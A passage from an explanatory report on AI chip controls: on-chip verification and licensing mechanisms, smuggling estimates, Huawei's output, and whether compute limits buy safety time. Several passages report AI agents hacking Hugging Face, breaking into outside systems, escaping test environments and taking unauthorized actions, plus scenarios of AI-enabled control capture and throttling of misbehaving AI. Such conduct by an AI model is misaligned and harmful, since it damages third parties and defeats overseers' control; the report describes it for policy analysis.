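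Another method, proof of training, relies on repeating parts of the work. The developer regularly saves copies of the model during training and notes which data it used next. The chips log a short code computed from each copy, which would no longer match if anyone altered the copy. Later an inspector picks some stretches of training at random, repeats them, and checks that each leads from one saved copy to the next. If the developer had faked 1% of the stretches, repeating 300 of them would expose at least one with a probability of

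1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The inspector needs the model and its data to do this, so the two sides would have to agree on a computer cluster they both trust. Researchers have not yet produced a version that is both provably secure and efficient. Even a perfect proof would cover only the training the developer declared. Ruling out a secret run would also require meters to account for the rest of the chips' time.

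### Licences that expire

An expiring licence could stop a violation, which meters and proofs can only reveal. The chip would hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. To refill it, the chip would generate a random number, the licensing authority would sign a new licence containing that number, and the chip would check the signature against a key built into its circuits. The owner couldn't reuse an old licence because its number wouldn't match the new one. In one proposal, a chip with no allowance left would drop to 1% of its normal speed.

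The engineer James Petrie has designed a version with thousands of small, independent off-switches spread across the chip, so an attacker would have to defeat many of them. Ten thousand switches of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a switch that includes defences against known attacks.

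If chips needed a new licence every 30 days to keep working, a thousand chips smuggled just after renewal would supply at most 720,000 chip-hours, about a quarter of what DeepSeek reported using to train V3. Shorter licences would give smugglers less time to use the chips, but if a hospital lost contact with the licensing authority, its chips would stop working sooner. A government could also attach safety conditions to each renewal, as it could to an export licence.

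### Watching and limiting the links between chips

Chips that train a large model together must exchange enormous amounts of data. A device attached to the cables between them could record this traffic and help an inspector recognise a training run. The chips could also restrict the traffic. Under one proposal, they would communicate at full speed within an approved group and at less than one gigabyte a second with chips outside it.

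A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. Sending it once takes half a second at the H800's 400 gigabytes a second, and more than three minutes at one gigabyte a second. Ordinary training methods exchange data so often that the slower link would make them impractical. Some newer methods tolerate slow connections. INTELLECT-1, which was trained across several continents using one of them, exchanged data only once every 38 minutes. At that rate, a three-minute transfer would take less than a tenth of the total time. It is unclear whether such methods can train models at the frontier. If they can, limits on link speed won't prevent large training runs, and inspectors will have much less traffic to recognise them by.

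### Slowing a chip without stopping it

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, July 2026) describes a control for a different danger, an AI system that may be misbehaving on chips its owner is allowed to have. Switching the chips off would also stop any other work on them, so the design instead makes AI workloads wait longer for data from the chip's memory.

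Three of the design's four controls reduce the size or speed of a memory that the whole chip shares, and the fourth limits how fast each part of the chip can reach its own small memory. In simulations of Nvidia's A100, cutting the shared memory to an eighth of its size made a language model read prompts 80% more slowly but hardly affected how fast it wrote answers. Making the shared memory eight times slower to respond slowed the writing of answers instead, with little effect on reading prompts. The changes took effect in well under a thousandth of a second and needed very little extra circuitry.

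An AI system slowed to a fifth of its normal speed would need five hours for an attack that usually took one, so people would have longer to investigate. But an AI that could spread to five times as many chips would make up the lost speed. Ma and Forzani suggest that a detector on the chip or a signed order from outside could trigger the slowdown, but they don't design either one. Their simulations covered models answering questions, so the results don't show how well the design would slow training.

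### What is ready and what isn't

The table shows where Ansari placed the main mechanisms in April 2026:

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' records, monitoring of electricity use, physical inspections |
| Needs engineering | Location checks by software, registries of chips, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research | Meters on chips, proof of training, confidential computing for large jobs, expiring licences |
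| Still an idea | Limits on links built into chips, training runs that start only when several governments sign |

These ratings reflect one researcher's reading of published work, and chipmakers may have made more progress in private. Ma and Forzani's design came out three months later and probably belongs in the third row, since it exists only in simulation.

Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If chipmakers started now, they would reach that point between 2032 and 2034. Until then, governments will have to rely mainly on the measures in the first two rows, which can support export controls and reporting rules but can't directly stop a forbidden training run.

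### Guarantees between states that distrust each other

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would combine several of these mechanisms in one device. A small "guarantee processor" would sit beside the AI chip in a sealed case and inspect everything going in or out. It could count operations, record which data a developer used, and block jobs that broke an agreed rule. Governments could update the rules without replacing the hardware, which is why the guarantees are called flexible. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its keys and might permanently disable the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how the device could also confirm that it was in a permitted area without revealing its location.

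A worldwide limit on computing power would need something like a guarantee processor if countries refused to let foreign inspectors examine their models. But neither China nor the United States would be likely to trust one that only the other had designed. In *Part III* of a series on flexHEGs, Aarne and Petrie (2025) recall the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

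They suggest several ways round this. The two sides could adapt an open design that anyone can examine, or create a new one together and justify every choice. If the sides couldn't cooperate that closely, each could build its own guarantee processor, and every device would contain both. The device would lock if their outputs differed, so a backdoor in one would be useless without a matching backdoor in the other. Aarne and Petrie think the second processor might raise the cost of security from about 5% to 10% of the cost of the device. Each side could also build the sealed cases for the other's chips, which would give it a strong reason to make them hard to open.

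Both sides would oversee the factories and take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one in a thousand and a cheat had slipped in 1,000 altered devices, they would find at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If 5,000 devices had been altered, the probability of detecting at least one would be over 99%. Sampling is therefore a good defence against training a frontier model in secret, which would take thousands of altered devices. It protects poorly against theft, because a single altered device might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system, and sampling would miss that device 999 times in 1,000.

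Nobody has yet built a flexHEG and tested it against physical attack. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) compares six layers of checks and concludes that those on the chip could reveal the most about how people use it but still face unsolved technical problems.

### Tampering and security holes

A chip's owner can take it to a laboratory and try to break its controls. Ansari thinks that companies trying to avoid a rule would mostly tamper with software, and that current protections can in principle prevent this. Well-funded criminals might measure a chip's power use to work out its key, or disturb its voltage while it checks a licence. A government could cut into a chip and rewire it, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical. Sabotaging the design or the factory would be more effective, because every chip would then have the same flaw.

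Ansari therefore argues that breakable controls are good enough if breaking them costs companies and criminals more than obeying the rules, and if governments that break them leave traces an inspector can find. The H100 may not meet even this standard. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says the chip's protection against reinstalling old firmware is probably too weak, so an owner might be able to restore a version with a known flaw.

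The controls could also create new weaknesses. A hacker who stole the key that signs licences might be able to shut down chips in hospitals and banks. Nvidia has objected to kill switches and backdoors for similar reasons. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, replies that the bill doesn't require kill switches, and that chips already report their temperature and power use. This answers the objection for location checks, since a server that can only request a signed number from a chip can't turn it off, but not for expiring licences, which are designed to let someone turn chips off.

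Trade associations want proof that location checks work globally before any law requires them. The CAIS Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can test the checks at that scale without first installing them. CSET proposes letting companies try different methods before the government chooses one, which would answer much of the industry's objection.

### Buyers' trust, privacy and older chips

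Foreign buyers may not want chips that send information to the American government. CSIS asks in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* whether such measures would preserve or erode global trust in American technology, and buyers who lost that trust could turn to Huawei. IAPS argues that location checks could increase trade, because a government that knows where chips are has less need to ban sales to whole countries. The prospect of easier imports should appeal to buyers in Malaysia, who now need a licence, but it offers nothing to buyers in countries that can already import freely.

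Location checks reveal little private information, since they are accurate to tens of kilometres at best and the owner has usually told the seller where the chips are going. CSET proposes that an independent organisation run the servers for these checks, so that neither chipmakers nor buyers control the results. Records of how people use chips are more sensitive, because competitors could use the size and timing of a training run to predict when a company will release its next model. A flexHEG could keep most of this private by reporting only whether the owner had obeyed the rules, but then everyone would have to trust the flexHEG.

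Most chips in use today lack the more ambitious features. Firmware updates can add location checks to an H100, but a guarantee processor would require new hardware. If the world's compute keeps tripling every year, chips made before these features are introduced will provide a ninth of the total after two years. If it only doubles each year, they will still provide a quarter, so limiting the supply of new chips would keep the old ones important for longer. Even a ninth would be millions of chips, enough for many large training runs. Aarne and Petrie therefore want governments to register and monitor large stocks of older chips.

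### Who holds the keys

Whoever can renew or refuse licences has power over everyone who depends on the chips. The United States could threaten to shut down another country's data centres during a trade dispute. A government could also use the controls against its critics, or a large AI company could persuade officials to refuse licences to its competitors. Better engineering doesn't solve this problem, because none of these abuses depends on a technical flaw in the controls.

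In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) argue that where AI agents handle a data centre's scheduling, security and access, a faction or a cloud company could also end up in full control of the computers, leaving the lawful government unable to stop what ran on them. Regulators would then be shut out at the points where they had expected to step in. Sahoo and Shenk worked through an invented example by hand, so they show how this could happen but not how likely it is.

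The usual answer is to divide the keys among several governments, but the effect depends on the voting rule. If every government must approve each renewal, any one of them can shut down everyone's chips by refusing. If a majority is enough, the majority can shut down the other countries' chips. If chips keep running unless every government votes to stop them, a country that breaks the rules can block a shutdown with its own vote. Aarne and Petrie consider a basic set of rules for chips to follow when governments disagree. This would prevent a sudden shutdown, but the governments would have to agree beforehand on what the chips could still do.

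Location checks avoid most of this danger because they give their operator information but no direct control over the chip. But they are also the least able to stop a dangerous training run.

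## How chip controls leak and wear out

Few chips in use report their location, so export controls still depend mainly on paperwork, inspections and honest distributors. Chinese developers get restricted computing power by buying smuggled chips and renting chips in other countries. They also buy less powerful chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers, and better methods let them do more with the chips they have. All this has kept them within months of the American frontier, though American developers still have far more computing power.

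### Smuggling and resale

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the high end, smugglers would have supplied most of China's total.

Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first estimate starts from public allegations outside China about missing or diverted chips, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI guesses that journalists and investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling, though the share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. A quarter would imply a total of 1.1 million, but Epoch AI lowers this to 530,000 because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. The second estimate multiplies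 the likely number of sellers inside China, where selling the chips is legal, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gives about 700,000.

Two other estimates are similar. CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, and ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent estimates would be, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed some of CNAS's assumptions about sellers. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller handles, all three estimates are probably off in the same direction.

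Trade records provide separate evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the difference, although customs figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a higher estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. If those chips deliver as much computing power per watt as OpenAI's, they amount to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. That is near the top of Epoch AI's range, though the estimate also covers much of 2026. The article's public evidence is at least $11 billion of suspicious server trade this year. Customs records don't separate AI servers from ordinary ones, but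 the servers from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. Outsiders can't check the 1.5-gigawatt figure because most of the data behind it is private.

Investigators can trace very little of this trade to particular shipments. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that studies illicit networks, identified 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, together worth about $13.4 million. The US Commerce Department has had few people to look for the rest, with one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia in 2023.

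Even so, the controls make chips scarcer in China. The black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million by November, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

### The Megaspeed case and the Nvidia hearings

Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power in the allegations that Epoch AI counted, and neither has gone to trial. One involves servers made by the American company Super Micro, and the other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or in another country.

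On 8 December 2026 American prosecutors linked the two cases. They accused Shuwei Shao, who runs a Chinese electronics company, of paying for Nvidia-based servers for Megaspeed and its customers and arranging for the servers to be shipped to China, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). They say he conspired with Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw and a former sales manager at the company to divert more than $2.5 billion of servers. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Shao and the former sales manager are fugitives. A former Super Micro contractor pleaded guilty in October.

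Prosecutors haven't charged Megaspeed or Super Micro. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and Super Micro blames "three rogue individuals". The guilty plea is good evidence that somebody diverted servers, but no court has found that Megaspeed did.

The indictment is also relevant to estimates of how many chips leaked. In April, Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and the Super Micro scheme as separate, partly because Megaspeed reportedly had other suppliers. If the two overlapped, Epoch AI may have counted some chips twice. Excluding Megaspeed, the alleged total is about 171,000 H100-equivalents.

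Nvidia has changed its position on chip smuggling. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to CyberScoop. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but that Nvidia had followed the rules (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He also told Congress he had seen no evidence that Megaspeed was involved. Senators questioned him about his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, whom American officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the allegation.

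Nvidia says it didn't know, and a Republican senator has asked for Commerce Department letters that would show what officials had told the company (Gioino 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Nvidia has since delayed its quarterly report while it looks into possible export violations. What Nvidia knew matters a great deal legally, but much less for judging the controls. If the company honestly lost track of tens of thousands of chips, paper checks work badly even when the seller means to obey the law.

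### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that rent chips abroad only have to move data across a border, which is easier than smuggling heavy servers. Fortune (2025) reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data. They planned to build AI models on servers with Nvidia chips there and take the models home as files, so customs officers would have no chips to seize.

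By 2026 large data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of computing power for China's leading AI companies, as Parekh notes, and most of this use was legal until the November rule on remote access. The US government says that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, bought servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips and also rented computing power from foreign cloud companies (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*).

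There is no good public estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies rent in total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* calculates that around 9 million of the about 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent. That figure covers customers of every nationality, so it is only a loose upper limit on Chinese rentals. But Chinese companies would need to rent only 7% of the rentable chips to match the computing power Epoch AI thinks they got from smugglers.

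Renting is easier to restrict than smuggling because the owners of large data centres have known addresses, bank loans and a need for new chips. Before the new rule, Nvidia had set its overseas cloud partners a quota of 51% non-Chinese customers, according to Downing. Since the rule, it has reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Nanos and colleagues say that some data-centre owners with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and that banks have paused related loans.

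The effect on Chinese developers could be large. Moonshot reportedly expects longer gaps between its major releases if it loses all access to rented chips abroad. But a complete cut-off is unlikely, because the rule doesn't cover small clusters and Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from home.

### Chips made in China

Of the leaks in chip controls, American officials can do least about China's own chips once Chinese factories have the machines to make them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Their combined rated computing power equals that of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of what Nvidia will ship. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, does 8-bit arithmetic about half as fast as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

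The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 output shows how little of it Chinese suppliers can provide:

| Memory in the chip | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that Chinese factories can make | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory smuggled more recently | 80,000 |

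Chinese companies bought more than ten million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American controls on it took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use up their stock this year. No Chinese company yet makes HBM in large volumes, according to Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*. In early December Huawei told prospective buyers of a coming chip, the Ascend 960DT, to find their own HBM (Peddie (2026), in *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*). Its researchers plan to present a custom design in February, but that won't show that a factory can make it in quantity.

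If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI considered an implausible case in which Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory as Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, and its output still reached only about 11% of Nvidia's.

It is harder to say whether controls hastened the rise of Chinese chips. Deng (2026) writes in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, are set to dominate their home market as politics and China's wish for self-reliance speed up Nvidia's retreat. Some analysts expect Chinese chips to supply 90% of that market (Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*). Huang can cite such forecasts against the controls. But a company can have a large share of a market mainly because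 its competitors can't sell there, and market share doesn't show how many chips China has.

The controls brought Huawei more customers but made it harder for Huawei to supply them. Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia chips use Huawei's instead and find faults in its software, which Huawei can then fix. Epoch AI thinks this could make Huawei's chips much more useful, but so far the effect is small. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, failed even with Huawei's engineers there to help, and went back to Nvidia. China also wanted its own chip industry long before the 2022 controls. It set up its main state chip fund in 2014, and *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) puts the fund's investment at close to $100 billion. The controls have probably sped up Huawei's software development but slowed its manufacturing, and for now the manufacturing matters much more.

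Huawei's output is small next to Nvidia's, but it is still a lot of computing power. On paper, Huawei's chips from 2026 alone equal about half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Under optimistic assumptions about memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, not far short of the 20 million that all makers had sold by the end of 2025. China would still be well behind the United States, but it would have more than enough chips to build any model that exists today.

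### Getting the same result with fewer chips

Better methods weaken any fixed limit on chips. By the central estimate of Whitfill and colleagues, the compute needed for a given result falls 3.5-fold a year. A result that took 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore take

10²⁶ ÷ 3.5³ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

three years later. Egan gives a slower rate, a halving every eight months, which would leave about 4.4 × 10²⁴.

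This weakens thresholds such as the one in the new rental rule. The 758 or so H100s that a foreign data centre can rent to Chinese customers without a licence would now take more than five years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Three years from now, at the 3.5-fold rate, the same chips could get the same result in about six weeks. The government can lower the threshold, but it would then have to check many more customers.

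DeepSeek's models made this objection famous in early 2025. Its R1 model performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 just over four months after o1's release, with much less compute than comparable Western models. Egan replies that R1 fitted the existing trend, because repeating a result takes fewer resources than achieving it first.

Companies with more chips can also use the better methods. If American developers have ten times as much compute as Chinese ones and everyone's methods improve 3.5-fold, the Americans can still do ten times as much. They will use the extra capacity to build something new, while the Chinese developers catch up to what the Americans could do before. Controls can therefore preserve a lead at the frontier even though they can't stop any particular capability from spreading for long.

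A rough calculation shows how long that lead might be. Suppose compute triples every year in both countries and methods improve 3.5-fold. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows 10.5-fold a year. Developers with a tenth as much compute reach the leader's present level after

log 10 ÷ log 10.5 ≈ 0.98 years.

A tenfold advantage in chips gives a lead of about a year. If methods improved tenfold a year, the lead would be only eight months, though each month of lead would mean a larger gap in capability. These estimates assume that both sides use the same methods. American companies keep many of theirs secret, which should lengthen their lead.

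### Learning from American models

Distillation shortens American companies' lead. A developer sends many questions to a better model and trains its own model on the answers, which takes a fraction of the compute that the better model needed. Chip export controls have no effect on distillation because it doesn't involve transferring chips. American companies can block suspicious customers or keep their best models to themselves, but both reduce their sales.

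tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities into those developed at home and those derived from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, spying and other means. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it may contribute a lot and be relatively easy to reduce. If they're right, chip controls would work better alongside limits on distillation. The division also limits the AI Futures Project's argument that slowing American companies would slow China too, since progress based on Chinese chips and researchers would continue.

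### Training across many sites

A developer could also get round limits on single data centres by spreading a training run over several. Ten sites with 700 H100s each, running at 40% of their rated speed, could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about seven months if the slow connections between sites caused no delay. They would cause some, and it isn't clear how much at that scale. The intercontinental INTELLECT-1 run used about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth as much. For now, this method is more useful for repeating older results than for reaching the frontier.

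### Where Chinese models stand in December 2026

For most of 2026, Chinese models seemed to be catching up. In June, Bloomberg Intelligence put their performance gap with American models at 6%, compared with an average of 10–15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of about 3%. A Mozilla report put China's open models four months behind the American frontier (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*).

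More recent results favour the United States. On 8 December no Chinese model was in the top ten of the index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, 18 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In January the best Chinese model had been four points behind the leader.

Some of that change comes from the index, which now gives more weight to unpublished questions and complex agent tasks, where Chinese models do worse. But the gap also grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one. Chinese models have also lost much of their price advantage. Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at a cost of $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may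 fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

The November rule can't explain much of this, since developers had probably trained most of these models before it took effect. Earlier chip controls, tighter limits on distillation and the faster pace of American AI research may each have contributed. If the gap kept growing through 2027, after Chinese companies had lost most of their rented chips, that would be much better evidence that the controls work.

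### How long controls last, and against whom

Effective compute is growing 10.5-fold a year, so each doubling of China's compute brings it about three and a half months closer to the frontier. (The earlier figure of seven months ignored improvements in methods.) Smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total at the end of 2025. Without them, China would have been about two months further behind, or about four months at the top of Epoch AI's range. Stopping all smuggling would be worthwhile for a country whose lead is less than a year, but it wouldn't extend that lead to several years.

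About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI. At that ratio of about seven to one, the same method gives a present US lead of ten months, slightly more than the four to nine months in recent reports. Rented chips and distillation could account for the difference. At the ratio of 11 to one that Anthropic cites for tighter controls, the lead would be about a year, the low end of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for. These estimates treat each country as a single developer and ignore differences in skill, so they could easily be wrong by several months.

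Controls work best against China's largest developers, which need more chips than smugglers and small chip-rental companies can easily supply. The limits on memory and chipmaking machines should stay effective longest, since Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The rental rule could work quickly, but Chinese companies will look for ways around it, as they did with earlier rules.

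Chip controls wear out within a few years against anyone content with older capabilities. At the 3.5-fold rate, 200 H100s could in three years' time take less than six months to match the result of today's 10²⁶ FLOP run. Those chips cost about $6 million in 2025, and a buyer of that many is very hard to find among millions of legitimate buyers. Many people won't need to train a model at all, because they can download an open one. Chip controls may therefore give defenders around a year before a dangerous capability reaches China's best developers, and perhaps three before it is within reach of a small company almost anywhere.

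## Whether slower chip growth would buy useful time

A year's delay does little for safety if capability jumps as soon as the limit ends, or if nobody spends the year on safeguards. Only some limits lead to such a jump. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back part of their training in 2026, which provides some evidence about how companies use extra time.

### What happens when a limit ends

Suppose that for three years governments ban training runs larger than today's, but chipmakers keep selling chips. When the ban ends, developers can use three years' worth of new chips at once. This unused potential is called an overhang.

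To see how large the jump could be, count a developer's largest run today as 1 unit of effective compute. Assume, as before, that its chips triple every year and its methods improve 3.5-fold. After three years it has 27 times as much computing power and methods 43 times as good, so it could carry out a run of about 1,160 units. The table shows the largest run under different limits:

| Three-year limit | Just before it ends | Just after | Jump |
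|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,160 | 1,160 | None |
| No frontier training at all | 1 | 1,160 | 1,160-fold |
| No run larger than today's | 43 | 1,160 | 27-fold |
| No growth in computing power | 43 | 43 | None |

During a three-year ban on larger training runs, models still improve through better methods, but the developer keeps accumulating chips. When the ban ends, the developer can make its runs 27 times larger at once. That jump equals about 17 months of ordinary progress and takes it to where it would have been without the ban. Safety researchers will have had three years to study weaker models, but no time to study the models in between.

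If the stock of chips stops growing instead, no chips pile up. When the limit ends, capability continues from 43 units and reaches 1,160 about 17 months late. In this example, only the limit on chips still delays capability after it ends.

A limit on chip production could still leave an overhang, though a smaller one, if chipmakers kept building factories or stockpiling memory until the limit ended. But factories take years to build, so supply couldn't rise suddenly.

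Rules on how companies use their chips can also create an overhang. In Dean and Larsen's example, a rule cuts a company's capability research from 66% of its compute to 20%. A company that abandoned the rule could more than triple the compute for that research within days, a gain equal to about six months of ordinary progress. The AI Futures Project warns that computing power held back under an international agreement could cause very rapid progress if the agreement collapsed. To deter countries from leaving, it has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", which would threaten the chips on both sides.

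### If methods keep improving

The table assumes that methods improve equally fast under every limit. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop each of 36 improvements in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone were unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically.

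However, the compute needed for the more demanding improvements doubled every year. If that continued, an improvement that takes 1% of a company's research compute today would have a counterpart in five years that takes 32% of the same compute. The longer a limit on chips lasted, therefore, the more it would slow the search for better methods.

If methods kept improving 3.5-fold a year, capability would still advance during a three-year freeze on chips by about as much as it ordinarily does in 19 months. Models would improve gradually, and people could study each one as it arrived. A ban on training, by contrast, would let better methods accumulate along with the chips. The AI Futures Project points out that developers might also use the time to generate training data for later.

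### When the extra time arrives

Unlike a pause in training, which takes effect at once, limits on new chips work slowly because the old chips keep running. Suppose governments halved the growth of the world's computing power, so that it grew about 1.7-fold a year instead of threefold. At the rates above, capability would be about three months behind its old path after one year, and about eight months behind after three years.

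The AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most valuable late in AI development, when AI systems are already doing much of the research. Rushing is more dangerous then, and the systems can help more with safety work. A limit on chips has to begin years earlier to provide time at that stage. If Amodei is right that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within months, new limits on chip production would come too late to prevent it.

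In Gan's economic model, slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to grow, but it also exposes people to each level of risk for longer. If models at some level had a 1% chance each month of causing a catastrophe, the total chance would be about 11% over one year and 21% over two. Safeguards would have to roughly halve the monthly risk to keep the two-year total near 11%, although what people learned in the extra year might also make the next level safer.

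### What OpenAI and Anthropic did with their delays

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI responded by pausing work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

On 7 August OpenAI said that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI defines a model with such capabilities as one that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The company's safety framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on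 hold while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards and how the models behaved.

OpenAI spent much of the time on security engineering. It isolated programs written by its models, cut riskier work off from the internet and extended its monitoring. It also began applying its alignment methods at more stages of training, including methods that teach models to be honest about what they have done. Engineers can do much of this in weeks, unlike the theoretical problems that Soares thinks need decades.

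In September OpenAI paused training again after its agents escaped a secure test environment, because the upgrades it had made since the Hugging Face attack were insufficient, Kahn reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). The company promised to resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards and said it expected to pause again, Condon reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). The second pause shows that OpenAI was willing to stop again, but also that a few weeks of work had left serious weaknesses.

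Anthropic had also paused some of its work over the summer, after its models broke into outside systems during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks to add live monitoring and strengthen its test environments. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security targets before it could go back. Fortune (2026) reports that the company also built a system that automatically blocks a model's attempts to escape a test.

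In November Anthropic announced a different kind of delay, postponing pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company wanted to protect its model weights better against theft and improve the model's alignment. Rojas (2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*) reports that it is moving more than 100 technical employees from capability work to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. In six weeks, 100 people can do almost 12 person-years of work. Anthropic could have moved them without delaying the model, but the delay gives them a chance to finish some of that work before training starts.

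### How much the November delay slows capability

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but thinks this is slightly too low.

The figure comes from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which simulates how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. The simulated AI systems first automate coding, then AI research, and then nearly all white-collar work. The AI Futures Project considers METR's time-horizon trend the best single piece of evidence for when coding will be automated. Because the model's inputs are uncertain, it produces a wide range of possible dates, both with and without a given policy. The median is the middle estimate of the difference between the dates with the policy and those without it.

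Delaying a training run by six weeks probably sets Anthropic back by only a few days, because its other research continues. Methods improve 3.5-fold a year, or about 16% in six weeks, so a run that starts in January can produce a better model than the same run would have in November. The chips reserved for the run can also be used for experiments in the meantime. The main loss is that researchers have to wait longer for the new model's help.

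Amodei admits that smaller-scale research will make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. He still calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Both estimates can be right, since a company can lose ground to its rivals even if the pause barely changes when dangerous AI arrives.

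Other measures would have much larger effects, according to forecasts by Lifland and by Dean and Larsen:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
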